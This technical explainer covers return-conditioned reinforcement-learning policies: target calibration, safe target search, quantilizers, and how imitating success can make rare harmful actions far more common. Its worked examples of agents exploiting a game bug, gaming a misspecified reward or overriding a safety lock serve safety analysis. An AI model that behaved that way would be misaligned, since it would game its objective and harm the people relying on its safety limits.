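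In an invented example, a user runs 25 episodes at each of five targets:

| Target | Average return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 38 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 46 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 54 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 55 | 3.0 |

A request for 50 would yield an average of only about 42, halfway between 38 and 46. An average of 50 lies halfway between 46 and 54, so the user should ask for 70. If the curve is straight between the two tests, the estimated average at 70 has a standard error of $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}/2 \approx 1.4$ points. The user runs 100 new episodes at 70 and gets an average of 49.2 with a standard error of 1.0, so the true average is probably between 47 and 51. Halving that uncertainty would take 400 episodes.

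The new episodes matter most when a program tries many targets and keeps the one with the best result, because the highest of many test averages is usually higher than the return that target really gives on average. The highest of Dichotomy of Control's predicted returns is usually too high in the same way.

Calibration corrects only the error in the mean return. If a policy given a target of 70 averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10 across episodes, single episodes still typically miss 50 by about 10 points.

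### Fitting one curve to all the tests

Neighbouring targets usually produce similar returns, so a test at 60 is also evidence about 65. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves, makes use of this. Fitting it to the test results gives an estimate $\mu(z)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(z)$ for every target, including untested ones. A common choice for the correlation between the returns at two targets is

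$$k(z, z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(z - z')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

With a length-scale $\ell$ of 5, the correlation is 0.61 for targets 5 apart and 0.01 for targets 15 apart.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, applies this idea to policies with two targets. Each step of an episode brings a safety cost as well as a reward. For example, a robot might incur a cost whenever it leaves its permitted area. The policy is a constrained decision transformer, which takes a target reward $R$ and a target cost $G$ and subtracts from each what the agent has already accumulated. The user wants the highest average reward with an average cost of at most $b$.

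Wachi and colleagues first plotted the cost these policies incurred against the cost requested. One policy exceeded its target, another stayed far below it, and a third exceeded some targets and stayed far below others.

### How far the result can be from the target

Let $z = (R, G)$ be the pair of targets, $J(\pi_z)$ the pair of averages the policy achieves, $H$ the number of steps and $n$ the number of training episodes. Rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1. The main theorem states that

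$$\left\| J(\pi_z) - z - \frac{H^2}{\sqrt{n}}\,\mathcal{F}(z) \right\|_\infty \le \varepsilon(z) + o_P\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The bars with the subscript $\infty$ stand for the larger of the errors in reward and cost. The error therefore consists of a random part, $H^2\mathcal{F}(z)/\sqrt{n}$, a bias of at most $\varepsilon(z)$, and a last term that becomes negligible compared with the random part as $n$ grows. Quadrupling the training data halves the random part but doesn't reduce the bias. Unlike the one-sided bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, this one also limits overshoot.

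The function $\mathcal{F}$ is a random draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero. It depends on which episodes happened to be in the training data, so once the policy is trained, it is a fixed curve that we can measure with test episodes.

The bias limit is

$$\varepsilon(z) = \frac{2\bar C_z (H^2\epsilon + \delta) + H^2 c_z(\delta)}{\eta_z} + H^2\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_{\text{fit}}}{2}}.$$

Its symbols come from the theorem's assumptions:

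- **Near-determinism.** Each action has a usual next state, and a usual reward and cost that vary by at most $\delta$. The number $\epsilon$ limits how likely larger surprises are.
- **Coverage.** The requested pair has a positive probability density $\eta_z$ in the data.
- **A smooth density.** After any history, the density at the requested pair is at most $\bar C_z$, and it changes by at most $c_z(\delta)$ between that pair and pairs within $2\delta$ of it.
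- **Behaviour that ignores rewards.** The recorded actions may depend on past states and actions, but not on past rewards or costs beyond that.
- **A good fit.** The best policy the network can represent is close to the ideal one, with an average divergence of $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$. Training must also have a single best solution and enough regularity for standard statistical theory to apply.

A cost that simply counts violations doesn't have a finite density, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

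The bound is also too loose to predict the error in practice. With 200 steps, the fit term stays below 2 points only if $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is below five billionths. $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is also an average over all the returns in the data, but the proof applies this average to each target separately. A network that fits common returns well and a rare one badly could still have a small average.

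The theorem is more useful as a reason to expect a smooth curve. The random part is smooth if the network responds smoothly to its target, which justifies fitting a Gaussian process. But the theorem limits only the size of the bias, so the bias could change abruptly from one target to the next. The case for a smooth curve is weakest at rare targets, where $\eta_z$ is small and the bias may be large, and these are the targets where users most need calibration.

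### Searching for good targets safely

Trying targets at random could break the safety limit during the tests. Wachi and colleagues avoid this with a method called PLS (Provably Lifetime Safe Reinforcement Learning):

1. The user supplies a pair of targets known to keep the average cost within the limit.
2. The program runs 20 episodes at that pair and averages the rewards and costs.
3. It updates one Gaussian process for reward and another for cost.
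4. It works out which other pairs are safe, using the upper confidence limit on the average cost, $u(z) = \mu_g(z) + \alpha\,\sigma_g(z)$.
5. It tests the most uncertain of the safe pairs that could reveal further safe pairs.
6. When little uncertainty remains, it switches to testing the safe pair with the highest plausible reward, $\mu_r(z) + \alpha\,\sigma_r(z)$.

The safety margin in round $j$ is

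$$\alpha = \sqrt{2\log\frac{|\mathcal{Z}|\,j^2\pi^2}{6\Delta}},$$

where $|\mathcal{Z}|$ is the number of candidate pairs, $\Delta$ is the accepted probability of failure and $\pi$ is the number 3.14. With 1,000 candidates and $\Delta = 0.05$, the margin is 4.6 standard deviations in the first round and 5.7 in the twentieth. Take a limit of 20 and a pair with an estimated cost of 12. In the first round, an uncertainty of 1.5 gives an upper limit of 18.8, so the pair counts as safe. An uncertainty of 2 gives 21.1, so it doesn't.

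With probability at least $1 - \Delta$, every pair that PLS tests has an average cost within the limit. A second theorem guarantees that PLS comes close to the best reward among the pairs it can reach by safe steps. Both guarantees assume that the Gaussian processes describe the real curves and the noise correctly.

In theory, step 4 also uses a constant $L$, the fastest rate at which the cost can change with the targets. A pair $z'$ at distance $d$ from a safe pair $z$ is safe if $u(z) + L d \le b$. Wachi and colleagues set $L$ to 0 in their experiments. Taken literally, the rule would then make every pair count as safe once one pair did. The program presumably checked instead that each pair's own upper limit was at most $b$, which also ensures safety if the Gaussian process is right.

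A 20-episode test can easily miss a rare disaster. Suppose a policy normally has a cost of 12 per episode, but a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred. Its true average cost is about 22, above a limit of 20, yet 82% of 20-episode tests would include no disaster and give an average of 12.

The experiments covered nine simulated-robot tasks with cost limits of 20 and 40. PLS and the ordinary constrained decision transformer used the same kind of network and the same training settings, so comparing them isolates the effect of the targets. The ordinary version's targets were the highest recorded reward and the cost limit. The table shows some of the largest differences, with rewards scaled so that 0 is the lowest recorded return and 1 is the highest.

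| Task | Limit | Usual targets: reward | Usual targets: cost | PLS: reward | PLS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 20 | 0.47 | 44.6 | 0.41 | 15.4 |
| Drone-Circle | 20 | 0.60 | 22.4 | 0.59 | 18.0 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 20 | 0.68 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 8.4 |
| Ant-Run | 40 | 0.72 | 44.0 | 0.70 | 21.6 |

On Ant-Circle, the targets PLS chose brought the cost below the limit and reduced the reward slightly. On Hopper-Velocity, the usual targets had made the robot too cautious, and PLS gained reward by letting the cost rise closer to the limit. PLS kept the average cost within the limit on all nine tasks at both limits, while each of the six other methods exceeded it at least once. But PLS could learn from test episodes in the real environment, which the other methods didn't have. Wachi and colleagues also report that PLS occasionally exceeded the limit during its search, then quickly returned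 to safe targets.

PLS looks for the highest reward. To get a moderate reward instead, a user could have the program choose the safe pair whose predicted reward is closest to the target, although the experiments don't include this.

### Why a cost limit is not a target

Ranking policies by target error can favor an unsafe policy over a safe one. If the cost limit and the target are both 20, a policy that averages a cost of 22 misses the target by only 2 but breaks the limit, while a policy that averages 5 respects the limit but misses the target by 15.

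Subtracting costs from the target as they are incurred makes this worse. Suppose a car is asked for a total cost of 20 and has incurred 5 by the time it nears the end of its route. Its remaining target is 15, so the policy imitates recorded drivers who went on to incur 15 more, and the car drives dangerously because it started safely.

Training teaches the constrained decision transformer to match both a target reward and a target cost, although the user wants as much reward as possible and only needs the cost to stay below a limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mismatch as the method's main weakness.

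They also extend the bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to two targets, with coverage defined as the share of episodes that have both the requested return and the requested cost. If a tenth of episodes have the requested return but only one in 200 has both, the bound is about 17 times as large as for the return alone. High reward at low cost is often the rarest combination, because the fast drivers in the data are also the ones who crash.

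As stated, their cost inequality limits only how far the average cost can fall below the request. Safety requires a limit on how far it can rise above the request, and a policy whose average cost is far too high would still satisfy the inequality. The proof supports a two-sided version, as it does for the original bound.

Their own method, RCDT, changes the training loss to

$$-\sum_\tau W_\tau \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \cdot) \;-\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}[Q] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C],$$

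where the dot stands for the policy's usual inputs. The weight $W_\tau$ is larger for recorded episodes with high reward and low cost. The critics $Q$ and $C$ estimate future reward and future cost. During training, the penalty $\lambda$ rises while the estimated cost is above a reference level and falls while it is below.

Bai and colleagues compared the methods on 34 tasks, each with three cost limits. Costs in the table are fractions of the limit, so values above 1 are violations.

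| Group of tasks | Constrained decision transformer: reward | Cost | RCDT: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (17 tasks) | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

These averages hide violations on individual tasks. The constrained decision transformer exceeded the limit on 11 of the 34 tasks and RCDT on 5. On one of those five, in which a car has to drive in circles, RCDT's cost was 2.14 times the limit, compared with 1.78 for the constrained decision transformer. A policy can also break a limit on a task where its average is below 1. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, a policy whose cost is always 12 scores 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.7 even though it breaks the strictest limit.

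Calibration may give much of the same improvement without a new training method. On Hopper-Velocity, PLS reached a reward of 0.83 with the ordinary loss, and RCDT reached 0.80, though the comparison is rough because the two were tested with different sets of limits. RCDT needs no test episodes, but its penalty pushes the cost down whatever cost the user requests. This is useful when the cost only has to stay under a limit, but it would make RCDT less accurate for someone who wanted the cost to match a target.

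The right setting also depends on the training data. When Bai and colleagues removed the 40% of HalfCheetah episodes with the highest returns and retrained, the constrained decision transformer's cost rose from 0.04 to 1.64 times the limit, and RCDT's rose from 0.08 to 0.75 times the limit. A calibration for one trained policy therefore can't be reused after retraining on different data.

### Choosing a target from the recordings

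Testing every target becomes laborious when one network plays dozens of games with different scoring. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, have the program choose the target instead. Their network also predicts how likely each return is, $P(R \mid \text{history})$. The program favours high returns by sampling the target from

$$P(R \mid \text{expert}) \propto P(R \mid \text{history})\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right),$$

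where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the preference. It draws a new target at every step and doesn't subtract rewards from a fixed one.

This rule's weakness is that it uses the same range for every game. Suppose the range is −20 to 100, $\kappa = 10$, and the network assigns probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1% to returns of 20, 60 and 100. After reweighting, the program selects 100 as the target 47% of the time. If no recorded episode of that game scored 100, the 1% was only a prediction error, and the policy now receives an input that was absent from its training data.

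Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found games in which the rule could request returns that were missing from the data. For each game, their method, MTRO, replaces the exponential with the fraction of recorded episodes with return $R$ that came from an expert. They treat the last 10% of an agent's training episodes as expert play.

MTRO also corrects the network's predictions if they disagree with the recordings. It sets $\alpha$ to 1 plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and recorded distributions of returns over the first 20 steps. It then weights the predicted log probabilities by $1/\alpha$ and the recorded ones by $1 - 1/\alpha$, so the two count equally when the divergence is 1.

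Tatematsu and Wachi tested MTRO on 39 Atari games with an existing network and no further training. The typical score rose from 1.35 to 1.73, on a scale where 1 is the level of a human player. Scores improved by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in 4. In Breakout the score rose from 8.5 to 11.3, but in Frostbite it dropped from 0.50 to 0.19.

A return can have a high expert fraction because of luck rather than skill. If a return of 95 occurs only once in the data, in a lucky late episode, its expert fraction is 100%. The other terms reduce the chance of choosing such a rare return but don't rule it out.

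Tatematsu and Wachi suggest that small changes would let MTRO also select medium-level play. It would then choose a moderate target that occurs in the data, but someone would still have to run episodes to find out what return the policy achieves.

### What calibration cannot fix

Changing the requested return cannot produce a return outside the policy's range. In the gambling game, calibration would show that 1 is the best return to request and that the policy still falls short of it. The policy would have to be trained differently to stop taking the small gamble.

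The user can fill gaps inside the range more easily, by choosing between two targets at random for each episode. In the slot-machine example with $p = 0.1$, asking for 1 about 49% of the time and for 0 otherwise gives an average return of 0.3.

A calibration also holds only for the environment it was tested in. In Tang and colleagues' Connect Four experiments, the decision transformer's results for the same requested return fell steeply as the opponent improved, so tests against the weakest opponent would not have predicted its results against the strongest.

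Regular checks can reveal such a change, but only after some episodes have gone wrong. In the invented example, the mean return over 25 new episodes at a target of 70 has a standard error of about 2 points, so a drop from 50 to 44 would usually stand out, but a drop to 48 would look like ordinary variation. As published, PLS makes no such checks after its search ends and keeps the chosen targets for as long as the policy runs.

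## How far a target pulls the policy from its training behaviour

Calibration measures what return a policy achieves at each target, but not how the policy achieves it. If the reward ignores vases, two delivery robots may both average 50 points while only one knocks over vases. When the training recordings come from careful people, such accidents are rare, and the user needs to know how much more common the accidents can become when the policy pursues a target.

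### The quantilizer guarantee

Quantilization, a method proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts a precise limit on this increase. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) summarizes the method. A quantilizer samples at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted base distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. With $q = 0.1$, the agent then picks at random from the best tenth of what a human might do.

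Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal definition. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution. The quantilizer takes each action above the utility threshold with probability $D(a)/q$. The action at the threshold gets whatever probability is left over, and the agent never takes the others. So for every action,

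$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ causes, which the utility function may ignore. The expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

Suppose one human action in 10,000 causes an accident that costs a million dollars, for an average of \$100 per action. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ then causes at most \$1,000 of damage per action on average, even if nobody knows in advance which actions are dangerous. This bound holds even if the dangerous actions have the highest utility, in which case a maximizer would take one of them every time.

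Taylor also proved that no other method gets more utility with the same guarantee. If an agent takes some action $a$ with probability above $D(a)/q$, and that action is the only harmful one, the agent causes more than $1/q$ times the base distribution's harm. An agent that must stay within the limit for every possible kind of harm therefore has to keep the probability of each action at or below $D(a)/q$. It gets the most utility by giving the best actions their maximum probability first, which is what a quantilizer does.

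The guarantee covers harms that the utility function omits, but not benefits. Suppose half of all human actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10, so the average hidden effect is zero. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ might select only the harmful half and average −10. Carey shows that if hidden effects are at most $c$ and average at least $-k$ in the base distribution, the quantilizer's average is at least $-k/q - c(1-q)/q$. If hidden benefits and harms are both unbounded, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

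Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which the reward the agent sees differs from what the designer wants. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximize this reward leaned forward and fell over. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard than the maximizing agents. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on a driving task and a pinball game. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the 3,835 robot episodes is 38 episodes, while the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is about 4.

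In Carey's theory, each "action" on these tasks is an entire policy, but in the experiments each quantilizer was a network trained to imitate the recorded episodes with the highest returns. This is the selective imitation that Brandfonbrener and colleagues analysed, and it is closely related to a return-conditioned policy with a high target. Imitating the best episodes is equivalent to choosing a good policy only if the returns don't depend on luck.

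### Three ways to choose the target

Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, considers a decision transformer that first learns from human recordings and then keeps training on its own episodes. The post describes three rules for choosing the target return:

1. **Fixed return.** The user always asks for the same return, such as 100. Marks compares this to a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option meeting a set standard.
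2. **Percentile.** The program asks for, say, the 95th percentile of the returns so far, and raises the target as the returns improve. Marks describes this as a quantilizer and prefers it to the other two.
3. **Exponential weighting.** The program draws the target at random, with a preference for higher returns that grows exponentially. The rule that Lee, Nachum and colleagues used for Atari games is of this kind.

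In a deterministic environment, we can calculate how far each rule moves the agent from its recorded behaviour. A perfect learner asked for a return of $z$ reproduces the recorded episodes that returned $z$. If these make up a share $P(z)$ of all recorded episodes from the starting state, each becomes $1/P(z)$ times as frequent, and no harm can increase by more than that factor.

Asking for exactly the 95th-percentile return is therefore not quite quantilization. If 1,000 different returns are equally common, each occurs once in 1,000 episodes, so the limit is a factor of 1,000. Asking for any return in the top 5% would give a limit of a factor of 20.

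To compare the rules, suppose that the returns 1 to 10 each occur in about a tenth of the episodes, and that in one episode out of a million the agent exploits a bug in the game and gets a return of 30.

| Rule | Probability of exploiting the bug |
|---|---|
| Fixed target of 7 | 0 |
| Top 10% of returns | 1 in 100,000 |
| Exponential weighting, $\beta = 1$ | 99.97% |

A fixed target keeps the agent near its training behaviour only if the requested return is common in the recordings it was trained on. A fixed target of 30 would make the agent exploit the bug every time, though the bug is exploited in only one in a million recordings.

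The third rule is equivalent to maximizing reward with a penalty for straying from the recordings. Let $D(\tau)$ be the probability of episode $\tau$ in the data, $R(\tau)$ its return and $\beta$ the strength of the preference. The program draws a target $R$ with probability proportional to $P(R)\,e^{\beta R}$, and the policy reproduces the episodes with that return. Each episode then has probability

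$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{D(\tau)\,e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau D(\tau)\,e^{\beta R(\tau)}.$$

For any other distribution $p$ over episodes, substituting this definition into the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p[R] - \frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,D) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)\Big].$$

The left-hand side is the average return minus the penalty. The last divergence is zero when $p = p^*$ and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ maximizes the left-hand side. Marks gives this result in an appendix and credits a discussion with Ben Edelman. Developers often use the same penalty when fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning.

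The penalty does little to stop the agent from exploiting the bug, because it grows only with the logarithm of an action's rarity. With $\beta = 1$, exploiting the bug every time earns 30 points and incurs a penalty of $\log 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$, for a net score of 16.2. Always collecting 10 points incurs a penalty of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, for a net score of 7.7. A quantilizer limits every action to at most $1/q$ times its original probability, however much reward the action earns.

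The equivalence holds only when outcomes don't depend on chance, because choosing a target does not control the result of a gamble. In the gambling game, exponential weighting with $\beta = 1$ selects a target of 5 about 95% of the time. The policy then takes the big gamble, and its overall average return is about −4.75. An agent that maximized its average return minus the KL penalty would take the safe action 97% of the time and average 0.88.

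Retraining on the policy's own episodes also weakens the limits, because each round starts from the behaviour of the previous one. If each round selects the top 5% of episodes, the limit relative to the original recordings is a factor of 20 after one round, 400 after two and 8,000 after three. Marks suggests always taking a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the human recordings. If the latest policy supplies the other half, the limits still grow, but more slowly, to 20, 210 and 2,110. Marks hopes new behaviour will spread gradually enough for people to notice it and give negative feedback.

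### How luck breaks the limit

Chance can break the limit in a single round, even with a target that half the recordings achieved. Suppose an episode begins with a random event that leads to state A or state B with equal probability. In A, the agent succeeds whatever it does. In B, only action $x$ succeeds, and the behaviour policy takes it 1% of the time. The user would rather see $x$ only rarely, because it means overriding a safety lock. Out of 10,000 recordings, we can expect the following:

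| State | Action | Result | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | any | success | 5,000 |
| B | $x$ | success | 50 |
| B | any other | failure | 4,950 |

The agent succeeded in 5,050 recordings, or 50.5%. Keeping only these raises the share with $x$ in state B from 0.5% to 50/5,050, or 0.99%. This is an increase by a factor of just under two, in line with the limit of $1/0.505 \approx 1.98$.

A policy trained on these successes and conditioned on success takes $x$ whenever it is in B, because every successful recording that passed through B contains $x$. The environment still leads to B half the time, so the policy overrides the lock in 50% of its episodes, 100 times as often as the behaviour policy did.

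The filter removed almost all the episodes that went through B, so B makes up only 1% of the successful recordings. The policy can copy the actions in those recordings but not the luck of landing in A. If $x$ had been a one-in-a-million action, the filter would still have about doubled its frequency, while the policy would have used it a million times as often as before.

A formula shows how bad luck produces this increase. Take an episode that achieves the target $z$. As before, $h_t$ is the history up to and including state $s_t$, and $P(z \mid \cdot)$ is the behaviour policy's probability of still achieving $z$. Multiplying the Bayes ratios from every step and regrouping them gives

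$$\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_D(\tau)} = \frac{1}{P(z \mid h_1)}\;\prod_t \frac{P(z \mid h_t, a_t)}{P(z \mid h_{t+1})}.$$

The first factor is the ordinary limit. Each later factor is the chance of success just before a random event divided by the chance just after it. Without randomness, all the later factors are 1. In the example, landing in B reduces the chance of success from 0.505 to 0.01, a factor of 50.5, so the product is $1.98 \cdot 50.5 = 100$. After each piece of bad luck, the policy takes rarer actions to reach its target.

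An agent can also lose the guarantee by quantilizing each action separately, even without bad luck. With $q = 0.5$ at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely. A reply to the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* points out that a hundred 99th-percentile actions in a row don't make a 99th-percentile policy. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

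*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids this by choosing the whole policy at once. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty hidden in the rewards and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm needs a description of the environment, which someone training a policy on recordings usually doesn't have.

### Seeing the price beforehand

A description $z$ that contains no information about chance restores the limit. By Yang and colleagues' lemma for Dichotomy of Control, a perfectly trained policy given such a $z$ produces the same distribution of episodes as the recordings labelled $z$. It follows that

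$$P_\pi(\tau \mid z) = P_D(\tau \mid z) \le \frac{P_D(\tau)}{P(z)},$$

so the expected harm is at most $1/P(z)$ times that of the recordings. Chance no longer matters, because the policy reproduces the whole mixture of lucky and unlucky episodes with that label.

In the example, the useful labels are "takes $x$ in state B" and "doesn't take $x$ in state B". An episode that went through A doesn't show what the agent would have done in B, so to keep the label independent of chance, the encoder must also give the first label to a random 1% of the episodes through A.

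| Label | Episodes through A | Episodes through B | $P(z)$ | Predicted success rate | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes $x$ | 50 | 50 | 0.01 | 100% | 100 times |
| Doesn't take $x$ | 4,950 | 4,950 | 0.99 | 50% | 1.01 times |

A policy given the first label behaves just like the policy told to succeed, taking $x$ in half its episodes, but the user can now see the risk before running it. Because 50.5% of the recordings were successful, success seemed to require only a small change in behaviour. Only 1% of the recordings have the first label, so the user can tell that harms could become 100 times as common, and may decide that a success rate of 50% is enough.

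When $z$ is a vector of real numbers, no single value has a positive probability. Yang and colleagues' procedure still gives a limit, because it picks the most promising of only $K$ values drawn from the prior. No value can become more than $K$ times as likely as in the data, so the expected harm is at most $K$ times that of the recordings. $K$ corresponds to $1/q$ in a quantilizer. With $K = 10$ in the example, the program draws the first label at least once in 9.6% of episodes, and the agent takes $x$ in 4.8% of all episodes, just under ten times the original rate.

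This limit holds only if training has removed chance from $z$ and the prior matches the data. If $z$ still reveals which state the agent will land in, the policy can exceed the limit, as it did with raw returns.

### When imitating success improves a policy

Telling the policy to succeed changed its behaviour greatly and raised its success rate from 50.5% to 100%. But an agent that keeps retraining on its own episodes can get worse at achieving its targets. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) explains this by dividing each round of training into two steps.

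The averaging step pools the episodes that the agent produced under different commands, which amounts to averaging its policies for those commands. The improvement step then reweights the pooled actions by how often each one leads to the requested outcome. This reweighting always helps, but the averaging can worsen the policy by more than the reweighting improves it.

The slot machine with $p = 0.1$, whose good arm pays 90% of the time, shows both steps. Suppose an agent responds perfectly, pulling the good arm when asked for 1 and the poor arm when asked for 0, and the user makes both requests equally often. In the pooled data, the agent pulled each arm half the time, so its average return was 0.5. After retraining on these data, the agent earns an average of 0.82 when asked for 1, down from 0.9.

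Eysenbach and colleagues give an example in which one round lowers the reward by 13%, and prove that further rounds can keep making a policy worse. More data or larger networks don't help, because the pooled distribution itself causes the loss. The damage is greatest when different commands require different actions in the same states. If the commands lead the agent to entirely separate states, averaging has no effect.

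One remedy is to collect new episodes under a single command. If the user of the slot machine always asks for 1, an agent that starts by pulling both arms equally often will choose the good arm 90% of the time after one round and 98.8% after two. With exact updates, this procedure converges to the best policy for that command, but it doesn't suit a user who wants a range of returns.

For that case, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second network to imitate the pooled data without any command, then multiply the old policy for each command by the ratio of the two networks' action probabilities. This cancels the averaging step. In the slot-machine example, the agent keeps pulling only the good arm when asked for 1. On standard goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement over ordinary training was only 3%, because the data was almost uniform and the problem had been hard to see. The improvement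 was 149% when some actions were much more common than others and 62% when some goals were.

### What success conditioning optimizes

Russo's proof that imitating successful episodes can't lower the success rate is consistent with the slot-machine example, because the two results use different baselines. Russo compares the new policy with the behaviour policy that produced all the data, which in the example is the pooled policy. On that comparison, the return rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Eysenbach and colleagues prove the same kind of improvement over the pooled policy. Their negative result compares the new policy with the old policy under the same command, and on that comparison the return falls from 0.9 to 0.82. When all the data come from one command, the two baselines are the same and the guarantee applies to every round.

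Russo also identifies the optimization problem that success conditioning solves. It belongs to the family of trust-region methods, which improve a policy as much as they can while limiting how much it changes. Here the measure of change is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \beta)(s) = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \beta(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\beta(a \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy. Let $d(s)$ be the average number of visits to state $s$ per recorded episode, $d^+(s)$ the same average over successful episodes only, and $I(s)$ the action-influence. With $V(s)$ as the behaviour policy's success probability from $s$, the conditioned policy solves

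$$\max_\pi \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta)(s) \le \sum_s d^+(s)\,I(s).$$

The objective estimates the gain in the success rate, assuming that the agent visits the same states as before. The limit on change comes from the data rather than from a setting the user chooses, and it is large if the behaviour policy's choices made a large difference to its success. The success probability from every state rises by a proportion of at least $I(s)$. In the pooled slot-machine data, $I(s)$ is 0.64, which matches the rise from 0.5 to 0.82.

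A limit on the chi-squared divergence restricts rare actions more than the same limit on the KL divergence. Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action one time in a million. With a limit of 1, the new policy could take this action about 10% of the time under the KL divergence, but only 0.1% under the chi-squared divergence. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$, which has a chi-squared divergence of 1, would take it at most two times in a million.

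Russo concludes that exact success conditioning is conservative and can't cause a dangerous shift in behaviour. The example with states A and B shows that this doesn't extend to harms outside the definition of success. In state B, the action-influence and the chi-squared divergence are both 99, because success there depends entirely on an action that the behaviour policy took 1% of the time. But B accounts for only 0.99% of the successful episodes, so it adds $0.0099 \cdot 99 = 0.98$ to the total change. The agent overrides the safety lock in half its episodes even though the constraint holds exactly.

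The same weighting affects Russo's proposed method for predicting the improvement without new test runs, which is to average the chi-squared divergence over the states in successful recordings. The correct average here is 0.98. But with only 50 successful recordings, there is a 61% chance that none went through B, which would make the estimate zero.

Training errors in such states are also easy to overlook. If a network's prediction loss on successful episodes exceeds the minimum by $\Delta$, its success rate differs from a perfect learner's by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $M$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the perfect learner visits a state to how often the successful recordings did. The main text of Russo's paper inverts this ratio, but the proof uses it correctly. In an environment without chance, $M$ is 1. In the example, it is 50.5, and a network that takes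 $x$ only half the time in B has an excess loss of 0.007 but succeeds in 75% of episodes instead of all of them.

### Thresholds

The guarantee concerns the probability of success, so it covers the average return only if success reflects the average return. In the method Russo describes to ensure this, the program rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then counts each episode as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. A policy's average success rate then equals its average rescaled return, so imitating the successes can't lower that average.

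In practice, people more often count an episode as a success if its return reaches a threshold. The gambling game shows how this can help or hurt:

| Episodes the policy imitates | Average return |
|---|---|
| All | −2.17 |
| Random successes, by rescaled return | −1.69 |
| Return of at least 1 | −1.38 |
| Return of at least 5 | −5 |

Russo explains such differences by expressing the gain from a threshold, relative to the gain from random successes, as the product of two numbers. One is the square root of the ratio of their action-influences, which measures how much more sharply the threshold separates the actions. The other is the correlation between an action's chance of reaching the threshold and its average return.

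For a threshold of 1, these numbers are 1.84 and 0.91, so the gain is 1.68 times as large. This threshold separates the safe action from the gambles more sharply and still mostly favours actions with a high average return. For a threshold of 5, the correlation is −0.81. Only the big gamble ever reaches 5, and it has the lowest average return, so the very sharp separation now lowers the user's average return.

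In Russo's example, a slot machine has 99 volatile arms that average 0.5 and one reliable arm that averages 0.9. At first, raising the threshold favours the reliable arm and increases the gain. Beyond a certain point, the volatile arms are more likely to reach the threshold, and the policy does worse than plain imitation.

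## Asking for a moderate return as a way to satisfice

A quantilizer stays close to human behaviour but still picks from the actions with the highest utility. A user can instead ask a return-conditioned policy for a moderate return, such as 50 points when the best recorded episode scored 100. The policy might then act as a satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough.

### The case for a moderate target

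In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks compares two ways to make a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image until a classifier is as certain as possible that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model, which learns to produce new examples like its training data, gives an ordinary picture when asked for one captioned "cat". Marks expects a similar difference between agents. An agent that maximizes a score may bring about a strange outcome that scores well, while a policy that imitates people with a given score should behave like one of those people.

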